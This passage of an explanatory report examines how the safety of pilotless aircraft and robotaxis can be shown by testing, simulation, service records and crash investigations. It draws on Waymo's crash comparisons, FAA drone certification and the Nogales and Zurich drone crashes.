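Evidence from earlier models can count towards a new one. In the Bayesian method, an analyst starts with a belief about the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with test results. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an analyst who starts with no knowledge of a system, and then sees it run for some period without failure, should give it an even chance of lasting that long again. She would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving it an even chance of another billion. A strong prior can greatly reduce the testing needed. If an older drone has flown 2 million hours without failure and she treats them as fully relevant, the new drone needs only 1 million failure-free hours to support a rate of one failure per million hours. If she counts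 only a tenth of the old hours, it needs 2.8 million. The calculation doesn't determine what share to count, and software engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.

A company's past success with a development method supports only modest prior confidence in its next system. If the method has produced eight good systems out of eight, the same reasoning gives the ninth a 90% chance of being good. The remaining 10% chance of missing the target is too high for this record to help much in establishing a failure probability of one in a billion.

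Accelerated tests make an hour on the bench count for many in service, for instance by running a motor hotter than normal. They assume that the extra stress speeds up the same failures that service would cause, by a known factor. Extra stress can instead make a part last longer, as it did in de Havilland's tests of the Comet, the first jet airliner. A section of its cabin lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles on the ground, but two Comets broke up in 1954 after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights. The company had earlier loaded the same section to about twice its working pressure, which made the metal around the windows more resistant to fatigue. Software can't be made to fail sooner by running it hot. Butler and Finelli point out that a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so a test bench can't run it much faster, and something must also check each answer.

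Computers have since become fast enough to simulate enormous numbers of hours, and a simulator can make rare dangers happen more often. If another car cuts in sharply once every ten hours in real traffic, a simulator can produce a cut-in every 36 seconds and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Shuo Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and reduced the testing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The method assumes that engineers know how often real drivers make such manoeuvres.

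Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that when simulated hours are easy to produce, the doubt shifts from the number of hours to the accuracy of the simulator and the program that judges its results. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out some hazard, such as the wind between two towers, that would bring an air taxi down once in 100,000 hours. On average, this possibility alone would add one crash in ten million hours, which is 100 times the limit of one in a billion hours. Another trillion simulated hours would not reduce the doubt about the simulator, but some real flights between towers might.

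Engineers can also stage rare situations in the real world. If an air taxi has eight motors that each fail once in 10,000 hours, a motor fails about every 1,250 hours, so 300 natural failures would take 375,000 hours. A test crew could switch off a motor 300 times in a few weeks. If the aircraft stays under control every time, the rule of three puts its chance of crashing after a motor failure below one in 100, or fewer than one such crash in 125,000 hours. Car companies do something similar on closed courses, using a dummy that steps out from behind a parked van. Engineers who rely on staged tests assume they know which situations matter and how often they arise. Three hundred repeats at the same height in the same wind also provide less evidence than 300 failures under different conditions.

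### Testing the whole drone

For small drones, the FAA tried to rely almost entirely on testing. Makers could earn a type certificate by flying the complete aircraft through a long programme, called durability and reliability testing, instead of having its parts analysed in the usual way. According to ASTM (2020), a standards body, the route was open to electric drones that stayed below 400 feet, kept away from open-air crowds and flew with no more than 20 per pilot. Their kinetic energy could not exceed about 34 kilojoules, which is more than 100 times the energy EASA considers too low to kill, so a drone the FAA considered "low-risk" could still kill someone.

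The M2, a four-rotor drone from the American company Matternet that carries up to two kilograms for up to 20 km, was the first to finish certification. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020) for the M2 proposed that Matternet show by test, among other things, that the pilot could regain control after a lost link and safely break off a flight. The agency issued the type certificate in September 2022, after what Matternet describes as a four-year evaluation.

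The FAA wrote similar criteria for several drones and explained its reasoning most fully in its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Flirtey F4.5, a 17-kilogram delivery drone. The drone must fly throughout its operating limits without losing control, leaving its permitted area, failing to complete a flight or making an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery zone. When asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, the FAA answered that none would be. A drone industry group wanted makers to be able to trace and fix a failure without restarting the count, but the FAA disagreed. The FAA was right statistically, because a repair makes the drone slightly different from the one that flew the earlier hours.

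Makers must also deliberately cause probable failures, such as a dead motor or a lost satellite signal. The FAA declined requests from EASA and others to require a structured software process or DO-178C because it wanted to judge the drone as a whole. It also did not require proof that emergency equipment such as a parachute works, only proof that carrying it does not disturb normal flight.

The published criteria for the F4.5 contain no number of hours. The FAA agrees on the test programme with each maker, and expects more hours for parcel delivery in a city than for farm work. *How Matternet’s drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification*, by Matternet's law firm, Hogan Lovells, mentions "thousands of flights" for the M2. If there were 5,000 flights of 15 minutes each, all without a failure, they would total 1,250 hours, and the rule of three would give an upper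 limit of one loss of control per 420 hours or so. The SORA formula allowed a five-kilogram drone over a suburb one loss of control per 40,000 hours, and showing that by testing would take 120,000 hours without a failure.

Matternet's M2 also had some service experience. Aerospace America reports that UPS had flown deliveries with it in North Carolina and Florida suburbs for about three years under an exemption.

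The FAA originally proposed that a drone could fly only over areas no more densely populated than its tests had justified. The agency dropped this limit because an area's population density can differ from the density along a flight path, which might follow a park through a city. Under the final criteria, the tests and the certificate's limits depend on the operating environment the maker describes. This is more sensible for any single route, but it gives outsiders no density figure to compare with the hours flown.

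EASA commented that a long test programme would discourage design changes, and the FAA said it was still working out how to handle such changes. The FAA issued airworthiness criteria for Wing's Hummingbird in January 2024 (FAA, *Airworthiness Criteria*, 2024). Under the proposed Part 108, delivery drones would not need a type certificate, so makers would have less reason to seek one.

EHang reported a much larger programme for the EH216-S, with more than 40,000 test flights "for adjustments", over 500 specific test items, and formal conformity tests in 65 categories with more than 450 items, according to a company account reposted by AAM International. These tests covered areas such as structural strength, flame resistance, toxic gases and data links. They check whether the aircraft meets particular rules but do not measure how often it fails.

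If each flight lasted ten minutes, 40,000 flights would total about 6,700 hours. With no serious failures in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about one in 2,200 hours, roughly 450,000 times higher than one in a billion. EHang's account doesn't give the hours or the failures. EHang also used the flights to adjust the aircraft, so the early ones probably tested a somewhat different design. CAAC must therefore have relied mostly on analysis to accept that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable".

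### Why airliners earn trust

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, starts from the same arithmetic in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). No test or calculation can establish a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, yet airliners are extraordinarily reliable and people are right to trust them. Downer argues that this trust comes from long service and cautious design. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, investigators study their accidents in detail, and makers change their designs slowly, so most of a new model has already flown for years on older ones. Because the changes are small, engineers can judge the new design's reliability from the old one's service record. He contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied for anyone to check their calculated safety against experience.

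Concorde was a radical design, and its small fleet flew for 24 years without a fatal accident, logging well under a million hours. Even a million such hours would not have ruled out a fatal accident rate of one per about 330,000 hours. In July 2000 a Concorde crashed near Paris, killing all 109 people aboard and four on the ground.

Even small changes can be unsafe. The 737 MAX was a revision of a design with decades of service, but the flight control function involved in its two crashes was new. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to a part that cannot bear it. They added that some large software programs eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to do harm as good.

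Many engineers would accept most of Downer's account. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* (2023), by McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, four of them at NASA, describes established safety measures as little more than "cumulative scar tissue" from past accidents. Until TACA flight 110 lost thrust in both engines in 1988, engineers did not know that certification tests had to treat ice separately from water. Calculations are still useful, because a fault tree can reveal a shared cooling system even if nobody believes the final number.

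### Aircraft with no predecessor

The EH216-S and Wisk's Generation 6 have no similar predecessors. If Downer is right, nobody can know before they enter service that they meet a limit of one in a billion. Their motors and computers may have a record elsewhere, but that is weak evidence that the whole aircraft is safe. McCormick and colleagues are particularly worried about multicopters whose digital flight controls have no independent backup, because a pilot cannot take over the individual rotors.

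Their main answer is to introduce new technology slowly, starting where a crash would do little harm, such as crop spraying over fields kept clear of people. Operators should monitor it closely and share what goes wrong, even with competitors. Airlines followed a similar path with jet engines, and regulators let twin-engine airliners fly far from the nearest runway only after the engines had built up a long record.

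The table uses the rule of three to estimate how long a fleet of 100 drones flying three hours a day would take to demonstrate the loss-of-control rates that SORA assumes.

| SORA grade | Assumed limit on losses of control | Clean hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 10 days |
| SAIL IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 100 days |
| SAIL V | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 2.7 years |
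| SAIL VI | 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 27 years |

A delivery company could realistically demonstrate SAIL IV by flying over farmland before it moves to suburbs, though SORA doesn't require it to start there. An air taxi maker could run its aircraft as freighters first. Fifty of them flying eight hours a day would need about 20 years to support a claim of one crash per million hours, roughly the severe accident rate of airliners in the 1960s.

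Engineers can also design an aircraft so that they need to prove less through testing. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter, describes a way to calculate the risk of systems with a specialised architecture. In Littlewood and John Rushby's version, a complex controller has a backup so simple that it may contain no errors. Suppose 30,000 test situations show that the complex controller mishandles fewer than one dangerous situation in 10,000, and engineers put the chance of any error in the backup at one in 1,000. Even if a flawed backup always failed along with the main controller, the pair would mishandle at most about one dangerous situation in ten million. If such situations arise once in 100 hours, that is at most about one failure in a billion hours. The calculation covers only design errors. The figure of one in 1,000 is a judgement about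 whether the backup's specification and proof are right, which test flights could not confirm.

Test hours over farmland are also only partial evidence of safety over a city, where the wind is rougher, satellite signals bounce off buildings and there are few places to land. The first flights over a city therefore have to take place without some of the evidence. An operator can limit the risk by starting with a few aircraft on a few routes, but people living under those routes will bear more than their share of the remaining risk.

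## Accident rates in service

Anyone who knows how many accidents a vehicle has had, and how far or how long it has travelled, can calculate its accident rate. Airlines have flown enough for their rate to be very informative, and one robotaxi company, Waymo, has driven enough for its cars to be compared with human drivers. Pilotless aircraft have flown much less, and their operators publish little beyond totals.

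### Piloted aircraft

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. Eight of them were fatal and killed 394 people on board. The fatal accident rate fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. If an average flight lasts about two hours, the 2021–2025 rate is roughly one fatal accident per 11 million flight hours.

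Even with this much flying, the number of fatal accidents varies widely from year to year. IATA recorded one in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025, while the rate for all accidents stayed between 1.16 and 1.42 per million flights. Much of the variation in fatal accidents is probably due to chance.

Small aircraft and helicopters are a closer comparison for an air taxi than airliners are, because they also make short, low flights. American general aviation, which is mostly private, business and training flights, had roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours in the early 2020s, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The US Helicopter Safety Team's figure for helicopters is slightly lower, at around 0.7. Per hour, a helicopter is roughly 75 times as likely as an airliner to have a fatal accident.

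IATA's count of 394 deaths excludes people killed on the ground, including at least 19 who died when an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025. In *The Risk of Groundling Fatalities from Unintentional Airplane Crashes* (2001), Kimberly Thompson, Frank Rabouw and Roger Cooke estimated that an average American had a 1.2 in 100 million chance per year of being killed on the ground by a crashing airplane. The risk varied about a hundredfold with distance from an airport and fell quickly beyond the first two miles.

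When the United States had about 280 million people, American aircraft killed three or four people on the ground a year. They flew roughly 45 million hours a year, which works out to about one death per 13 million hours. The European drone target of one death per million hours allows more than ten times that rate. Part of the gap arises because airliners spend most of their time far from any house, while delivery drones would spend most of theirs above houses. Still, these figures make the target look more lenient than EASA's comparison with crewed aviation suggests.

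### Delivery drones

Zipline, an American drone delivery company, has published the largest totals. In January 2026 it announced more than two million deliveries and 125 million miles, and it reports no serious injuries. At an assumed 60 mph, that distance took about 2.1 million hours. If the drones killed nobody, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.4 deaths per million hours, which is close to the European target.

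This is the strongest service record of any pilotless civil aircraft, but it is weaker evidence of safety over cities than the total mileage suggests. Most of those miles were flown by a small fixed-wing aeroplane that drops parcels by parachute, largely over rural Africa. For home deliveries in American suburbs, Zipline uses a different aircraft, which hovers and lowers the parcel on a line and has a much shorter record.

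Wing had made more than 750,000 deliveries by early 2026. If each flight took ten minutes, that would be about 125,000 flight hours. Even with no deaths in that time, the true death rate could be as high as about 24 per million hours. Amazon's MK30 drone has had several crashes that drew federal attention, but Amazon does not regularly publish its flight hours, so the drone's crash rate is hard to calculate.

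US regulators' data are not enough to calculate an accident rate for drones. A drone operator must notify the NTSB if somebody dies or suffers a serious injury, or if a drone with an airworthiness approval suffers substantial damage. The FAA's ordinary small-drone rules also require a report when somebody loses consciousness or when damage to other people's property exceeds $500. A drone that falls into an empty garden and breaks a rotor may meet none of these conditions. These rules give the public a fairly good list of the worst events, but no count of near misses or flight hours.

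### Three totals for the EH216-S

In late 2026, three published flight totals for EHang's air taxi seemed to disagree.

| Date | Flights | Where |
|---|---|---|
| August | Over 3,000 | Hefei and Guangzhou together |
| September | Over 5,000 | Hefei alone |
| October | Nearly 100,000 | 23 countries |

The first total comes from 大皖新闻 and the second from an EHang executive whom 闫 quotes. If both are right and count the same thing, the Hefei service made at least 2,000 flights in about five weeks, or more than 55 a day. That seems a lot for a service that carried only invited guests and journalists, although several aircraft on a short sightseeing loop could manage it. More likely, the August figure was out of date or the two totals start from different dates. The September figure is for "pilotless passenger flights", which may include flights by passenger aircraft with nobody on board.

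The worldwide total of 100,000 flights in Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) covers a much broader category. EHang has given the same figure for the whole EH216 series, which includes firefighting and cargo versions. EHang probably made more than 40,000 of these flights to test and adjust the aircraft before certification. Neither EHang nor Xinhua has published how many of the 100,000 carried people.

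Neither later report shows that public ticket sales have opened since August. The September report describes commercial operation as still to come, and Xinhua's October video doesn't show whether its passengers paid.

If all 100,000 flights lasted ten minutes and nobody died, the aircraft flew about 16,700 hours, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of one fatal accident in about 5,600 hours. The fatal accident rate in American general aviation is nearly 20 times lower than that limit. The EH216-S may be far safer than a light aircraft, but it has not flown enough to prove it. To show with 95% confidence that its fatal accident rate is no higher than general aviation's, EHang would need about 300,000 hours without a fatal accident, or 1.8 million ten-minute flights. The 5,000 flights in Hefei most resemble the planned service, and if they also lasted ten minutes each without a death,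 they give an upper limit of one fatal accident in 280 hours.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes an online comparison of their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's crash data come from reports filed under NHTSA's mandatory reporting order, and the human figures come from state police records and estimates of traffic volume. Most of the method is designed to make these two sets of data comparable.

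The first adjustment is to calculate the human rate by counting vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because a robotaxi fleet records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but the comparable human rate is one per 100 miles because each driver has had a crash. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing crashes by total miles would make robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

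Waymo then matches the human benchmark to the roads its cars use. It counts human crashes only in the counties where it operates, and includes only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Because crash rates vary within a county, it weights each small area's rate by the share of Waymo miles driven there. It cannot adjust for time of day because hourly traffic counts don't exist at this level of detail.

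The last adjustment is for crashes that human drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because nobody has a good estimate of how many of those go unreported. The ranges in the table reflect uncertainty in Waymo's counts but not in the human rate.

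| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

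Waymo's advantage differs greatly by crash type, since a car can avoid running a red light much more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind by a distracted driver. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. The reduction is only 48% for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The choice of what to display also favours Waymo somewhat. In June 2025 Waymo reorganised the site around the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). The figures for minor crashes can still be downloaded but are less favourable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a Waymo study of the first 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Waymo argues that minor crashes are the hardest to compare because it reports scrapes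 that a human driver would ignore.

The benchmark also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. This is consistent with police files, which also leave out untouched vehicles, but it can hide real harm. In the most dramatic case in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane, and a driver trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet off the road. That crash would not count against Waymo in this comparison.

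### Checks by outsiders

The most useful independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports on automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and kept 736 usable crashes after removing duplicates, crashes on private property and crashes under manual control. They then read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, instead of scaling up the crash figures for human drivers. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the crashes.

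Sixty-four of those crashes involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymos ran into the back of another car 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymos 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

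The two analyses reach similar overall results but differ widely on San Francisco. Waymo finds its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%. The insurers' study finds that driverless Waymos had 76% fewer injury crashes there, and only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Most of the difference comes from the human baseline, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in the insurers' study. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the insurers' study used the average for the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's method is the better match in principle, but its results depend more on the details of the model. Across cities, its cars' rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes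 per million miles, while its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71.

The institute found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on only two crashes, too few to support a firm conclusion.

Insurance claims data don't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers in the same postal areas. Waymo had nine property-damage claims, compared with 78 expected for human drivers, and two injury claims, compared with 26. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the reductions as 88% and 92%. They were still 86% and 90% against drivers of the newest cars, so Waymo's modern vehicles explain little of the difference. Liability claims mostly reflect fault, so they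 complement crash counts that ignore it. However, some of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the injury comparison relies on only two Waymo claims.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, so it can include companies that publish no mileage. Intersection crashes make up a smaller share of all crashes for self-driving cars than for human drivers, as expected if they fall by more than crashes in general. This method cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

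The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed the descriptions of 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reviewers found only one case in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly share the blame, a low-speed collision with a child near a school. Waymo's likely mistakes mostly involved stopping in a bad place. The company wrote the descriptions, though inventing details would be risky because footage from its cars' cameras could contradict them.

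### Two deaths and three rates

None of these studies settles whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, which is the question behind the strongest public criticism of the company's record. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, noted that Waymos had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, although Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told him that Waymos had driven fewer miles per death than average American drivers, who cover about 80 million.

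The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that this calculation mixes two units. Waymo's rate counts involvement in fatal crashes, while the human rate counts deaths across all vehicles, so a crash between several cars raises Waymo's rate more. The engineer Phil Koopman, a frequent critic of the industry, prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved. One crash involved seven vehicles and the other three, so Waymo's share is 0.47 deaths.

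| How to count | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Raifman: fatal crashes for Waymo, deaths for people | 1 per 64 million miles | 1 per 80 million miles |
| Fatal crashes per vehicle, for both | 1 per 64 million miles | 1 per 56 million miles |
| Deaths divided among vehicles, for both | 1 per 270 million miles | 1 per 80 million miles |

The same two crashes therefore make Waymo look slightly worse than people, slightly better, or more than three times better, depending on the comparison. The Argument is right that the first row compares unlike things. Its larger point is that the case for Waymo's safety rests on injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough for a meaningful comparison.

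Newer data give slightly better evidence about deaths. The insurers' figures imply that human drivers in Waymo's areas have about one fatal crash per 45 million miles off the freeways, or about six over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. Waymo probably had two or three, because it had three crashes with serious injury or death, presumably including the two fatal ones. If its true rate were the same as that of human drivers, a count that low would still occur by chance between 6% and 15% of the time. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. It has now driven almost the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about two billion miles.

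Attributing crashes will remain difficult. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after the data ended, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. A crash count would include that death in full, although Waymo may have had no way to prevent it.

### Other objections

Empty cars may explain some of the drop in Waymo's injury crashes, but they cannot explain most of it. About half of Waymo's miles in California have nobody aboard, and Koopman expects robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis for this reason alone. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when somebody was inside. But airbags go off whether or not the car is empty, and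 airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

The results also depend on which human drivers the cars are compared with. The benchmark is the average of all drivers, including impaired and distracted ones, so the institute's researchers point out that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Missing mileage data also affects comparisons with professional drivers. A report in July 2026 argued that robotaxis would be more dangerous than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Miller (2026) rejects the finding, but most cities have no public figures that would settle the matter.

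Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and did not have the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI told The Argument that outsiders could have repeated the analysis but had not done so. The insurers' study has since resolved much of this objection, though it also relied on Waymo for the mileage. Liu also said that driving on slow city streets cannot be fairly compared with human driving in general. This criticism applies to comparisons with the national average, but both analyses exclude human crashes on freeways.

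Waymo's crash record reflects the performance of both its cars and the remote staff who help them. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the company to disclose how much help the staff give. An outside auditor has found that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry practice, but it is not clear from this finding how the crash rate would change if each assistant had to look after twice as many cars.

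More driving could also cancel some of the benefit. At 18% of the human injury rate, robotaxis could cover about five and a half times the miles they replace before injuries rose. A trip that replaces a train ride or a walk, however, adds some road risk from the first mile. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but that isn't the right condition.

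All of the above concerns one company. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) attributes the lack of a common safety measure to inconsistent reporting. Tesla redacts the descriptions in its crash reports, and American law does not require any company to report its mileage. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, according to Understanding AI, but the government publishes no crash data.

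### Whether an old record covers new software

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and several kinds of car. Liu doubts that crashes under versions 1 to 3 should count towards the current version's record, and Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo pools data across versions because smaller samples give weaker statistics.

How much is lost by restarting the safety record with each software release depends on the type of crash being measured. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles in December 2025, so it drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a release that lasted six weeks would cover about 23 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 87 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about 16. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, the increase to about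 31 would be fairly obvious. Human drivers would have had only about half a fatal crash, so six weeks without one would not show whether Waymo's fatal crash rate was lower than theirs.

A fleet this large can therefore restart its injury count with each software release and soon have good evidence again, but evidence about deaths always depends on older software. Past evidence may also not apply in new surroundings, and the insurers' researchers warn that their results may not hold in cities where Waymo has not yet operated.

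A drone company is far less able than a self-driving car company to start its safety record over with a new design. Zipline's two million hours with its old aircraft may give some confidence in its maintenance and operators, but very little in the new aircraft's propellers, flight control and delivery line.

### Why pilotless flight has no equivalent

Waymo could compare its crashes with those of human drivers because a federal order requires companies to report crashes, Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, and the police had already recorded millions of human crashes on the same streets. For pilotless aircraft, each of these kinds of data is missing or incomplete.

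Autonomous air taxis have not flown enough to establish an accident rate. If Waymo's cars averaged 25 mph, they have driven for nearly 11 million hours, about 650 times the flight hours assumed for the EH216-S. Air taxi collisions are rarely minor, so early warnings would have to come from lost radio links, failed motors, unplanned landings and departures from the permitted area. Operators log these events but rarely publish them. Airlines have long shared similar data confidentially with the FAA and one another, but this helps the people who run the system more than it helps a city council deciding whether to allow a landing site.

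The human baseline is the hardest part to establish. People have never delivered groceries to back gardens in piloted aircraft, so delivery drones have no direct human equivalent. Air taxis could be compared with helicopters, but helicopters do rescue work, crop spraying and training as well as short city flights. A fair comparison would have to match the type of flight, as Waymo's comparisons with human drivers match the streets. A comparison of drone and van accidents per parcel would also have to count the shopping trips that customers no longer make.

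Regulators could at least publish crash counts and flight hours. Under the FAA's Part 108 proposal, operators would send the agency reports on their flights. If the FAA published hours and losses of control by aircraft model and population density, outsiders could check SORA's assumed rates within a year or two. At one loss of control per 10,000 hours, a fleet of 100 drones each flying three hours a day would have about 11 a year.

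## What crash investigations found

Investigators can learn almost nothing from a single crash about how often a system fails, but they can learn precisely how it failed, then work back through the approvals, analyses and tests to find the one that should have caught the problem. None of the pilotless aircraft crashes below hurt anyone, though two came close. The fatal crashes involved an airliner and road vehicles.

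### Nogales, 2006: a lever with two functions

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed patrol aircraft weighing up to 4.5 tonnes, crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and an employee of its maker, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground station. The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator, and either console could control the aircraft.

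The pilot's screen froze, so he switched control to the camera console. One of its levers normally adjusted the camera's iris, and the lever's usual middle position locked the iris. Once the console controlled the aircraft, the same position shut off the engine's fuel. A checklist required him to match the levers before switching, but he told investigators he was in a hurry and did not use it.

An engine warning appeared four seconds after the switch, according to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007). Every fault set off the same tone, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped. The pilot could see that the aircraft was sinking but did not know why. He had the ground transmitter turned off so that the aircraft would climb to 15,000 feet and follow a stored route, as it was programmed to do without a radio link. It could not climb without an engine. It also saved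 battery power by shutting down its satellite link, which the automatic engine restart needed, and the transponder that showed controllers its position. The aircraft hit the ground about 17 minutes after the switch.

Almost none of the usual safety evidence existed before the flight. The FAA had waived its airworthiness requirement, partly for national security reasons. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) says the border agency had not required General Atomics to do a full system safety assessment. Assessors would probably have questioned a lever that could stop the engine after a change of console. Staff had also come to accept frozen consoles as routine. The NTSB's letter reports nine in three months, and its brief reports 16 since the previous December. Before take-off, a technician had cleared one fault by swapping circuit boards between the consoles, which may only have moved the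 problem to the backup.

The NTSB blamed the crash on the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the room. It made 22 recommendations, 17 of them to the border agency. The recommendations included distinct warnings for serious faults and stored routes that avoid people. A contractor had chosen the existing routes using website images, some up to three years old. The NTSB knew of a proposal to prevent pilots from switching consoles when the levers are in different positions, but in October 2007 it was still waiting for the details.

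### Zurich, 2019: the parachute that came off

On 9 May 2019 a Matternet M2 drone was flying back empty after carrying blood samples for Swiss Post. About a minute after take-off it began to shake. It had three motion sensors, but its software used only two, so when they disagreed it could not tell which was wrong. As programmed, it stopped the motors and released its parachute. The parachute's rope was attached around a sharp-edged arm of the drone, and the edge cut the rope when the parachute opened. The drone fell about 100 metres into a wood, about 50 metres from two kindergarten teachers who had children playing nearby. The teachers did not hear its warning siren. *Final Report No. 2390* from the STSB, Switzerland's accident investigation agency, does not establish what started the shaking, but suggests a bird strike or an already damaged propeller.

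Fifteen weeks earlier, a nearly identical drone had come down in Lake Zurich after a short circuit cut power to its satellite navigation. That time the parachute worked. Matternet installed a redundant power circuit and flights resumed on 15 April, according to IPC's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019). The repair addressed the short circuit but not the programming that stopped the motors. The STSB later observed that the January drone was still flying stably and could in principle have landed under power.

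Switzerland's aviation regulator had reviewed the parachute's design. In its reply to the STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 553* (2019), it conceded that the rope was a single point of failure, which both it and Matternet had overlooked. Within about four months, the regulator ordered a fix to the rope. Matternet added a second rope, covered the sharp edge, fitted a louder siren and cut the top speed by 20%. It also switched the software to the two sensors that were insulated from vibration, with the third as a backup.

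The final report came out four years after the crash, when the four-rotor M2 already had its American type certificate. Its recommendations included using more than four rotors for flights over populated areas. The STSB estimated that if each motor unit fails once in 1,600 hours, a four-rotor drone would lose one about every 400 hours and could then no longer fly. A six-rotor drone would lose two in the same hour only about once in 85,000 hours.

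### Amazon's drones, a crane and two cables

Two of Amazon's MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix, on 1 October 2025. According to NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes federal investigation records, Amazon's ground crews checked the area for obstacles twice a day, and that morning they checked it at 6:58. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone hit it at 9:49 while flying at roughly its planned height of 200 feet. The second hit it about nine minutes later, while the crane operator was looking into the first strike. The investigators' factual report gives no probable cause.

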